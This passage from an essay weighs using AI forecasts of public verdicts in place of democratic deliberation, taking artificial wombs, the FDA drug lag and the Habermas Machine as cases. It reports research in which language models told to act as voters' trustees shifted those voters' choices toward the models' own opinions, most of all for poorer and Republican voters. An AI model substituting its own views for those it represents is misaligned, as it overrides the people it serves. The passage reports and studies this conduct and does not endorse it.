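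The dispute isn't over, because in the same example a proposal that 40% of the poor support is twice as likely to pass if the affluent like it more than the poor do. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a similar point with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), asking whether this was close to what people had understood Gilens to mean. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent, because policymakers don't know the difference between the two groups' support and would have no reason to follow it. But policymakers wouldn't need to know the difference if affluent people were the ones urging them to act.

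The data also can't be used to test the influence of the very rich. Gilens's affluent group represents the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000. Enns notes that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much. He thinks the super-rich probably do have undue influence, but that other evidence is needed to show it. So the study does not establish that ordinary people's opinions have no influence, though some people's opinions may well have more than others'.

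### Who speaks and who gets a hearing

Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five people discuss how to redistribute income and decide either by majority vote or unanimously. When women were outnumbered in a group that decided by majority, they spoke much less than the men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when women were a large majority in such a group, or when a few women were in a group that had to agree unanimously. Most parliaments have a minority of women and decide by majority, which is worrying when the law is about pregnancy.

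Good organisation seems to help. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues studied small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or routine tendency for opinions to move towards those of socially advantaged members. Those groups had trained moderators, but most of a dozen years of national argument would have none.

Typically, only 8 to 13% of the people invited to an assembly agree to join, so its mix of opinions may also be skewed before anyone speaks. A cleaner who can give up nine weekends may have different opinions from cleaners who cannot, and balancing the group by age, sex or region does not correct for this difference.

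Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that an equal chance to speak is not enough, because listeners take some people more seriously than others. The people they ignore are often also those who sound unreasonable to people in charge. Asking everyone to be calm and moderate and to look for common ground therefore favours people who already have influence. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that everyone shares it.

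In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which they are present but others dismiss what they say or how they say it. She thought stories and passionate rhetoric belonged in democratic discussion alongside formal argument. At an inquiry into artificial wombs, an embryologist might present his arguments calmly while a woman whose sister died in childbirth shouts and cries. The inquiry's members could easily write down his arguments and remember only her distress, even though she had told them more about what a dangerous pregnancy does to a family.

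Neither criticism shows that discussion is hopeless. Many assemblies already hear from people with direct experience, and a good chair can keep the embryologist from dominating the discussion. A forecasting system might be no better at taking the woman's view into account, especially if its information about the debate came from written submissions, which come mostly from people who are comfortable writing them.

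### Faithful forecasts and corrected forecasts

An AI that accurately predicts the vote between groups A and B will predict 50.9% support, the result that unequal turnout would produce. If the real verdict lacks authority because half of group A stayed at home, a forecast of that verdict can hardly have more authority.

The designer could instead count everyone equally. The system would then report 47.5%, and the country would keep its ban. This may be a fairer result, but it is an estimate of what would happen under a process the designer considers fair, with weights the designer chose, rather than a prediction of the verdict the country would reach.

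Revel and Pénigaud note that pollsters make similar adjustments, giving extra weight to people from groups they expect to take part less. Few people mind, since a poll doesn't bind anyone. When the result becomes law, the details of the adjustment matter a lot. For example, someone has to estimate what the absent half of group A thinks, and the figure of 47.5% assumes that they agree with the members who voted. If 50% of the absent members were in favour instead of 40%, support with full participation would be 51%, and the correction would no longer change the verdict.

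Equal weights are not the only reasonable choice, either. Some people abstain because they don't care, and it would be odd to count their guesses as heavily as a campaigner's firm opinion. Others may care but lack the time because they work two jobs. A woman who cannot safely carry a child has more at stake than people in either group, and she might argue that her opinion should count for more. A parliament could debate these questions and set the weights by law, much as it sets rules for drawing constituency boundaries. But the same unequal turnout would have affected who was elected to that parliament.

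Correcting for who gets heard would be harder. The system would have to predict what quiet people would have said if others had let them finish, and how the rest of the country would have responded. There would be no real debate of that kind to check the prediction against.

Still, a corrected forecast could help a man in group A who misses the vote because of a double shift. He might be glad that it counted his opinion anyway, particularly if it saved him from a law that most people like him opposed. The objection from inequality is strongest here, because the forecast would give him more influence than the election would. But he could reasonably want to know whether the opinion it counted was really his.

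### Groups that models misrepresent

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well four language models from 2023 could represent social groups. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities such as Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. They then prompted the models to answer as members of the same groups.

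The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders wrote when imitating a group than to what its members wrote. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely indicates who wrote it. When the words "blind person" appear online, the writer is often a sighted person talking about blind people.

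The models also portrayed members of a group as too similar. The researchers sorted the answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. Models learn to produce likely text, so they tend to leave out a group's less typical members. Increasing the randomness of the output helped a little, but GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

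Those models are old, and Wang and colleagues expected the problems to last only while developers kept training models in roughly the same way. The problems persist in newer models. Besides simulating the Shin-Kori panel, Jang and colleagues had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions from national surveys as 640 invented Korean citizens. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups in the survey, the model got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties.

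On one question, 32% of simulated citizens aged 60 and over favoured tougher environmental penalties, the lowest share of any age group. In the real survey, 53% of people that age favoured them, a higher share than among people in their twenties. None of the six models got the direction of the difference between groups right in more than half of the comparisons. They did much better at comparing groups in the Shin-Kori test, so success on one topic is a poor guide to success on another.

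#### Models that decide what is good for people

A different distortion appears when a model judges what would be best for people instead of predicting what they would choose. In political theory, a delegate votes the way constituents want, while a trustee votes for what they think is best for constituents. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked four language models to act as both for 100 invented American voters.

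As a delegate, the model predicted each voter's choice. As a trustee, it scored the effects of voting yes and no on that voter's life. One version combined two scores for each option:

U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score)

Suppose a model gives a licence for artificial wombs a score of 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and gives a ban 60 in both. If α, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.8, the licence gets 48 and the model votes for the ban. If α is 0.2, the licence gets 72 and the model votes for it. Whoever sets α can therefore change the vote.

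The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion, with no voter in mind. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own opinion 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% of the time when it gave most weight to long-term interests. Agreement also rose for the other three models. Average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59% to 92%, and most of the models also favored more immigration by default.

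The change in instructions affected the votes cast for some groups much more than others. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the model's opinion 19% of the time under the delegate instructions and 62% under the trustee instructions, while the figure for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The figure rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

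The instructions had a better effect on questions where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Because the voters were invented, nobody can say what real people like them would choose after thinking about the long term. Predicting how a debate would change someone's mind is also a different task from judging her interests. But both require the model to go beyond what she now says, so its own opinions can influence the answer.

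This is a particular problem for forecasts corrected for unequal turnout, which would give more weight to the people who vote least. Poorer people vote less, and their simulated votes moved furthest towards the models' own opinions. A correction meant to give poor people more influence could end up giving more weight to the models' opinions.

In the example of groups A and B, if the corrected forecast put group A's support for artificial wombs at 44% instead of the true 40%, total support would come out at 50.3% and the licence would pass again. In the Shin-Kori test, the models' estimates for particular groups were off by much more than four points on average.

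### People outside any process

Some people would have no vote even if turnout were perfect. IPPR counts five million long-term, taxpaying residents of Britain who cannot vote in general elections because they aren't citizens of the UK, Ireland or a Commonwealth country. Some of them would want to use an artificial womb or would work in a clinic that has them. Children cannot vote either, and IPPR wants to lower the voting age to 16. Foreigners abroad might also be affected, for example if surrogate mothers in poorer countries lost their income.

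An AI could include all these people with little effort, but someone would first have to decide who belongs in the count. A vote cannot settle that, because someone must already have decided who may vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that including everyone affected, taken strictly, would give nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything. A forecast that included foreigners would predict the verdict of a wider group that no parliament represents.

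An AI can try to predict the opinions of teenagers and foreign residents, but people who do not yet exist have no opinions to predict. An AI could represent them only as a trustee, using somebody's theory of what is good for them. The verdict would also affect which people are born. Someone who existed only because of an artificial womb would probably be glad that the country had licensed it, but if the country had banned it, she would not have existed to complain. Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions, also has to guess about future people, but is a named official whom others can question in public.

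### Changing a process from outside it

Defenders of real deliberation reply that people can challenge and change an unequal process even if it excludes them. British women campaigned for the vote for decades and won it on equal terms with men in 1928. Enns cites research showing that even very disadvantaged Americans take part in politics in ways that matter.

In the vote on artificial wombs, group A could reverse the result by raising its turnout from 50% to 58%, and the licence would narrowly fail. An accurate forecast would already account for any campaign that was going to happen, so replacing the vote with the forecast need not change the result. But the members of group A would lose the power to turn out in greater numbers than expected, and organisers would have no reason to canvass them.

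Laws can make turnout more equal, too. When Australia introduced compulsory voting in the 1920s, turnout rose from 55% to 90%, according to Lijphart. Carey and Horiuchi found that incomes in Venezuela became more unequal after the country stopped requiring people to vote, which suggests such laws can also affect what governments do.

The reply is weaker when reform doesn't reach the people who need it. An essay in the Qatar Tribune (2021) describes a review of 24 experiments with get-out-the-vote campaigns. The campaigns raised turnout but on average made voters less representative of the public, because they worked best on people who resembled existing voters. The reply is also weaker when the politicians who would have to approve a reform owe their seats to the existing turnout. Lijphart gave his warning in 1998, and Britain's turnout gap between graduates and non-graduates doubled between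 2019 and 2024.

The reply fails completely for infants and future people, who cannot campaign for anything. Even a successful reform can come too late. British women who died before 1918 lived their whole lives under parliaments they could not elect. If group A won fair elections in twenty years, it could repeal a law on artificial wombs, but it could not undo what had happened to people in the meantime.

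Forecasts might also be open to challenge. Suppose the law required the government to publish the weights and let citizens contest them in court. A renters' union could then ask for a specific weight to be changed, which is easier than proving that an inquiry paid too little attention to its members. If the real process had excluded the same people for generations and its defenders could offer no realistic prospect of change, those people would have little reason to prefer it to a corrected forecast. But they would have good reason to ask for a say in setting the weights, which no forecast could give them.

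## The costs of waiting for a public verdict

Making a deliberation fairer usually makes it slower, and some people cannot wait. Suppose a country has been arguing about artificial wombs for eight years. An AI correctly predicts that the country will license them in four more years, and the machines would save 1,000 lives a year, mostly of women with dangerous pregnancies. If the country finishes the argument before adopting the rules it will eventually choose, 4,000 people will die who would have lived had ministers adopted those rules today. Critics of waiting can fairly ask what justifies those deaths.

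The best-known version of this complaint concerns medicines. Sam Kazman, a lawyer who campaigned against regulation, asked in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* how many people died while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still considering a new drug, if that drug will save lives once approved. Economists and doctors have argued about the answer for half a century.

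### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked its sale in the United States because she thought the testing inadequate. But American doctors could still give patients unapproved drugs as an experiment, and had no legal duty to tell them so. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

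Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected its safety evidence within a fixed time. That year Congress removed the time limit, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Proof that thalidomide worked as a sedative would not have protected anyone. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented such a disaster. That seems too harsh, since thalidomide had reached American women through loose control of experimental drugs.

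The law made approval much more laborious. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962, and more than 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Measuring the drug lag

Critics called the resulting delay in patients' access to useful medicines the "drug lag." William Wardell, a pharmacologist, measured it by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was less strict. Propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions, went on sale in Britain three years earlier than in the United States. The FDA then took another five years to approve it for angina, one of its main uses.

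Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. They found that new drugs caused few of the deaths from medicines. In one study of hospital patients, only two of 27 such deaths involved a new or recent drug. Britain also watched drugs more closely after they went on sale, using 80 part-time doctors to follow up suspected reactions.

Practolol, another beta blocker that critics said Americans were missing, weakens the comparison because American patients were lucky to have waited. Doctors in Britain later discovered that it could scar the eyes, and some patients lost much of their sight.

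Some estimates of lives lost are also too simple. Henninger writes in *Drug Lag* that beta blockers reached Europe in 1967 but the United States only in 1976, and cites an estimate that they save at least 10,000 lives a year. Multiplying that estimate by the nine-year delay gives 90,000 deaths. But by Wardell and Lasagna's account, the beta blocker propranolol had been on sale in the United States for minor uses since about 1968, and American doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for other conditions.

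Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate the law's overall cost to consumers. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years up to 1962, relating new drugs mainly to the size of the drug market. He used it to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

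The law might still have been worthwhile if most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, demand for new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but he found that it hardly fell. In Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because companies competed less. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

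At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales do not measure medical value, and cited a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should rarely use it. This criticism is serious because if doctors never learn that a drug is useless, demand for it never falls and Peltzman's method detects no waste. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that its list of important drugs was highly subjective. An economist on a later government review thought the evidence was too weak to judge the law's overall effect on consumers with confidence. Peltzman's forecast also relied on only 15 years of data and, like a predicted verdict, described a world nobody could observe.

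Later writers have sometimes made the findings sound firmer than they are. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* describes the evidence that regulatory delay kills as "empirical, quantifiable, and devastating" and credits Peltzman's 1973 paper with finding no measurable improvement in safety. Peltzman left safety out of that paper and analyzed it in a longer study. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative.

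### Visible and invisible victims

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman declined, partly because his case depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed, and nobody could name those.

The people who die because a regulator delayed a good drug are equally hard to identify, since they die of their disease and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The victims of a dangerous drug are easier to identify, so their families can testify and newspapers can print their photographs. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising approvals to count, but that his staff could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. Officials who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had good reason to wait. Seidman notes that people show the same bias elsewhere,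 spending almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer.

A minister deciding whether to allow artificial wombs would face the same incentives. If a baby died in one, there would be an identifiable victim, and people would blame the minister who licensed the clinic. They would not see the delay as the cause when a woman died in childbirth during the ninth year of debate.

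AIDS activists drew public attention to the people who were waiting for drugs to be approved. In October 1988 a large crowd demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" Activists also smuggled in unapproved drugs from Mexico. They argued that people with a fatal illness would willingly take risks that the FDA normally forbade. The agency had already cleared the AIDS drug AZT within two years of the discovery that it worked against the virus, despite its high toxicity. These patients said publicly what they would choose, so nobody had to predict it.

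### Accelerated approval

The FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, in 1992. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* describes it as a response to patients' demands for flexibility. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In effect, the FDA acts on a forecast, and the company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

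Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, who got cancer drugs early through this route between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or roughly five months each. But three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Only 45% of patients received a drug for a use that lengthened survival, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

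A forecaster who is often wrong can still do a lot of good, and waiting would have been a disaster for the patients who took the three best drugs. Checking the drugs after approval has worked less well. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 31 cancer uses had lost their accelerated approval by August 2025. In 23 of these cases, the original trial had no comparison group, and withdrawal took five years on average and more than ten in the slowest case. Of 67 uses still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed their deadline. The best drugs tend to be confirmed soonest, so a long delay is a bad sign. A government that adopted a predicted verdict and promised to review it later might also miss its deadlines.

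The general push for faster drug approval in the 1990s also harmed patients. The Los Angeles Times' *How a New Policy Led to Seven Deadly Drugs* (2000) reported that seven drugs approved since 1993 had left the market after reports of deaths and other severe side effects.

### How much error to accept

Drug trials usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that the best figure depends on the disease. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting a good one leaves them with their illness. They looked for the trial design that would minimise the expected harm from both mistakes, including harm to the people in the trial.

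In the working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put the best tolerance for error at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 16.6% for cirrhosis. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the usual standard. These figures assume that a drug entering the trial has an even chance of working. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance instead, the best tolerance rises to 51.2%.

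A country deciding whether to act on a forecast could reason in the same way, and demand less certainty when delay is deadly. But someone has to decide how bad each mistake is. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, doctors and others advise on this and that FDA officials make the final decision. The FDA has since become more open to one part of this approach. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports on new guidance for drug trials that combine fresh data with earlier evidence, though this is different from adjusting the tolerance for error to the disease.

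### What waiting costs

A simple model shows what is at stake for artificial wombs. Let q be the chance that a predicted "permit" is right, B the number of lives the machines save each year, T the years saved by acting on the prediction, and H the number of lives lost if it is wrong. Acting now gains, on average,

qBT − (1 − q)H.

Suppose q is 0.9, B is 1,000 and T is 4. If a mistake would cause 20,000 deaths, acting now saves, on average, 3,600 − 2,000 = 1,600 more lives than waiting. If it would cause 2,000 deaths, acting now saves 3,400 more. Anyone who would still wait must believe that deciding for ourselves is worth losing that many lives.

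The answer is sensitive to q. With H at 20,000, acting now does more expected harm than good if q is below about 83%. At 70%, the expected net loss is 3,200 lives.

The model also leaves out two difficulties. First, a correct prediction that the public will approve a device does not show that the device is safe. If the country would have licensed a dangerous device anyway, finishing the debate would only have postponed the harm. Second, H is measured in lives. Someone who thinks that artificial wombs degrade motherhood sees a harm that cannot be measured in deaths, and setting it at zero would decide part of the question against her.

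*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI itself. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could prevent most such deaths. If it raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below about 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

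Haggstrom finds this kind of case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The arithmetic doesn't account for who dies, and would equally justify killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. The surgical comparison also leaves out who has the authority to decide, since a heart patient decides about his own operation, while whoever launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone.

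### Whether legitimacy can be traded against lives

The model puts legitimacy and lives on one scale, which some people refuse to do. In the Senate hearings that Seidman describes, an FDA witness said he could not put a price on a human life or on a child's missing limbs. Yet the agency told the senators that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the risks, without measuring either. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the senators that they were choosing one set of deaths over another; refusing to compare the two would not have saved anyone.

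A better reason for refusing is that legitimacy may limit what a government is allowed to do, however much good it would do. A surgeon may not take one patient's kidneys without consent, even to save two others. Similarly, the lives a rule would save may not give ministers the right to impose it. But few people would apply this limit without exception. If a town were flooding while Parliament was in recess, most people would want ministers to send boats without waiting for a vote. More plausibly, self-government matters a great deal but can give way when many lives are at stake and time is short.

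People sometimes accept deaths so that they can decide for themselves. Hospitals let patients refuse treatment, for example, and some die as a result. But those patients bear the consequences of their own choice. When a country waits for a public verdict, everyone shares the benefit of taking part in the decision, while women with dangerous pregnancies bear most of the harm, and many of them might not have agreed to this. Defenders of the argument from procedural legitimacy need to justify that harm to these women, and the value of participation is a weak justification.

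Waiting is not neutral, because some rule applies in the meantime. If an old law happens to ban artificial wombs, the legislators who passed it probably never considered them, so the ban is not the society's verdict on them either. If no law covers them, clinics can open while the debate continues, and waiting leads to more deaths only if the predicted verdict would have prevented those deaths by restricting artificial wombs. Licensing them also imposes less on opponents than a ban imposes on women who need them, although the children gestated in them have no choice.

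### Harm that nobody can undo

Defenders of waiting reply that a country can end a debate at any time but cannot undo every effect of a rushed permission. If clinics gestated 5,000 babies a year and a defect appeared only at the age of six, about 30,000 children would have been born before anyone noticed it.

Deaths during the wait are just as irreversible, so this reply works only if waiting teaches people something. Suppose a year of trials would show for certain whether permission was right. If a mistake would cause 20,000 deaths, waiting for the results and acting only if they were good would save 0.9 × 1,000 × 3 = 2,700 lives on average, compared with a net 1,600 for acting at once. If a mistake would cause only 2,000 deaths, acting at once would be better, saving a net 3,400 lives on average.

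This justifies waiting for trials, but public argument does not produce the information that trials do. It may reveal other things, such as midwives' doubts about how clinics would work in practice. But a forecaster that could predict the whole debate might also predict those doubts, which would let ministers read them now.

### Backlash and precedent

A rule that people think was rushed may provoke a worse one. The 1962 law is an example, since photographs of deformed babies moved Congress to impose a requirement that had little to do with what was wrong with thalidomide. Many states also quickly passed new death penalty laws after the *Furman* ruling. Suppose that, in the model, adopting the forecast has a one in four chance of provoking a ban that lasts ten years longer than any the country would otherwise have had. The expected loss is 2,500 lives, more than the 1,600 gained. Nobody knows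 the real chance, and it might be small if most people already supported the machines.

Replacing one public debate with a prediction would also make it easier to replace the next. Officials could point to a success with artificial wombs when they proposed to skip a debate in which fewer lives were at stake. Accelerated approval of drugs grew out of the AIDS crisis and spread in this way, and cancer drugs made up more than 80% of its approvals between 2010 and 2020. That expansion was reasonable, because cancer is also deadly, but it brought the same difficulty in getting companies to finish their trials. A law could limit replacement to cases in which delay would kill many people, but someone would have to judge which cases qualified, and campaigners on every issue would say that theirs did.

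### Facts and values

Drug approval depends mainly on facts, while a country judging artificial wombs must also decide what counts as a harm and who should bear it. A failed confirmatory trial shows the FDA that its forecast about a drug was wrong, but no trial can do this for a country's moral verdict.

Drug approval also involves values, so the contrast is not complete. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that "if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". The FDA later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. Its dangers had not changed, but these patients had much more to gain from it than people who wanted a sedative.

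Drug regulators can often leave the last part of that judgement to patients and their doctors. A country can do the same for some new options, and then it should not need a single verdict. It cannot do this for artificial wombs, because the main risk falls on the child, not on the person who chooses the machine.

### Deliberating faster

Besides relying on a forecast today or waiting four years for a verdict, society can speed up the process that produces the verdict. The drug lag shrank without Congress repealing the 1962 law, because much of the delay had come from how the FDA worked rather than from the standard of proof. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new heart drugs, and staff blamed a single official who distrusted nearly everything companies told him. Managers moved him and others aside, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. A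 government report later found that officials had carried out a purge, partly by unlawful means.

The United States has since overtaken at least one European country in making new medicines available. *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany* (Blankart, Naci and Chandra, 2022) examined 599 medicines approved in either country between 2004 and 2018. It found that 92% were available in the United States and 80% in Germany, where approval typically came about four months later.

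Public deliberation also includes long periods when nobody is deliberating. France's convention on the end of life took nine weekends, but Parliament took three more years to pass the law. A country could set a date for the final vote at the start, pay people to attend hearings, and begin the debate while researchers were still testing the machine on animals. Britain did something similar with mitochondrial donation by overlapping ethical review and laboratory work.

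If these measures cut the remaining four years to two, a forecast would save only two years. With q at 0.9 and H at 20,000, acting on it would then lose 200 lives on average instead of saving 1,600, even if legitimacy were given no weight. With H at 2,000, acting on it would still save 1,600 lives on average, so faster deliberation reduces the loss from waiting but doesn't always eliminate it.

Shortening the debate also disadvantages people who are slow to organise. Professional campaigners can respond to a consultation within a month, but cleaners and night-shift nurses may only just have heard of it by then. Those running a shorter debate would need to do more to reach them. Otherwise, the verdict would come sooner because they were left out.

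## Uses of a prediction that leave the decision with people

A forecast can help a country decide sooner without leaving anyone out, provided that people still make the decision. Ministers could use the forecast about artificial wombs, or similar ones, in at least four ways that don't replace that decision.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A published forecast, or an AI summary of what people have said | Parliament, after its usual debate |
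| Mediation | Opinions that group members write, and predictions of which statements each would support | The members, who rank and criticise the statements |
| Provisional rules | A predicted verdict with an expiry date | Ministers at first, then Parliament |
| Agenda-setting | Forecasts for many new options at once | Parliament, which debates some options at length and others briefly |

### Advice

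Revel and Pénigaud worry that people will start by using an AI's account of public opinion as a compass and end up treating it as a geodetic marker, the fixed point from which surveyors measure. They follow Habermas in dividing democratic politics into two tracks. On one, people in cafés, unions and newspapers raise problems and try out reasons. On the other, parliaments and courts make binding decisions and have to justify them. AI-made accounts of opinion belong on the first track.

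Lazar and Manuali draw a similar line. They want language models kept out of formal decisions, but think the models could improve informal debate by filtering what people see online, simplifying official documents and translating for citizens who struggle with the national language. They admit the boundary between formal decisions and informal debate isn't sharp. A forecast published by a ministry is a borderline case. So is an AI summary of a public consultation, which Lazar and Manuali would accept if it were accurate enough. But they cite a test on comments sent to a US government agency, in which models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

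Summaries can also leave out the concerns of the people with the most at stake. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might include those only under "community impact" or omit them. Weinberg would show people how the system had classified their comments and let them object. This is a good safeguard for summaries, but it does little for forecasts, because people cannot check now whether a prediction of what they will think in ten years is right.

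A forecast meant as advice can replace parliament's judgment without any change in the law, if parliament gets used to approving whatever the AI predicts. Counting how often the two agree would not reveal this, since an independent parliament would also agree with an accurate forecast nearly every time. One precaution is to publish the arguments that the AI predicts will change people's minds but seal its prediction of the vote. Midwives could then start answering those arguments in the first year, and no minister could use the forecast to tell them that the result was inevitable.

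### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system for mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another. Each privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine then does three things:

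1. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
2. A second model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
3. The program counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading drafts.

The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to revise the winning draft, and the members rank the new versions.

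The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs so that similar drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three members favour licensing artificial wombs and two favour a ban, and the machine has drafted one statement for the ban and three nearly identical ones for licences. If each supporter of licences prefers a different wording, the ban gets two first-choice votes and each licence statement gets one. But each licence statement beats the ban by three to two when they are compared as a pair, so a licence statement wins.

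#### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues put 439 people into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to write group statements. These mediators received training and the promise of a bonus, but had no chance to revise their statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it provides little evidence about how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

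Groups were also less divided after using the machine. The gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a proposition grew by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The machine may not account for all of this change, because opinions seem to have converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. An analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements, matching their share, and 36% in the revised ones. However, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in only 20–26%.

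Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but 200 formed a representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly. These 200 met for an hour a week for three weeks and heard no experts. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

#### From mediation to replacement

In this system, a bad prediction might eliminate a draft the group would have liked, but it cannot make anyone endorse the drafts that remain. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, also suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes.

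The same paper considers how to involve many more people. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but if they ranked only their own table's statements, predictions would settle the rest. The temptation to do this would be strong because, as Low and colleagues point out, AI mediation saves the mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and come back. Their answer was to let AI agents take part instead.

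Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. For example, nearly everyone could endorse "artificial wombs should be available only with proper safeguards", but their agreement would not help Parliament decide whether to license artificial wombs. Lazar and Manuali suspect that some of the agreement in small experiments is also on statements like this.

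Other critics doubt that the procedure is deliberation at all. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that participants deal only with a machine, and that the experiments never measured whether they came to respect or trust one another. The 2024 paper reporting the experiments concedes that private mediation may miss the chance to build relationships. That matters less if the aim is to produce a draft for Parliament to debate than if it is to help the nurse who opposes artificial wombs keep working with colleagues who want them.

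*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two objections from 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the choice of training data, target and counting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The split vote over the ban is a small example, since a different counting method would have given the group a different statement. Tessler and colleagues argue in defence that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement, but rewarding a system for endorsement does not specifically favour statements of that kind.

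Mediation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If people who distrust AI also tend to distrust artificial wombs, the groups would lean towards licensing before the deliberation began.

### Rules that expire

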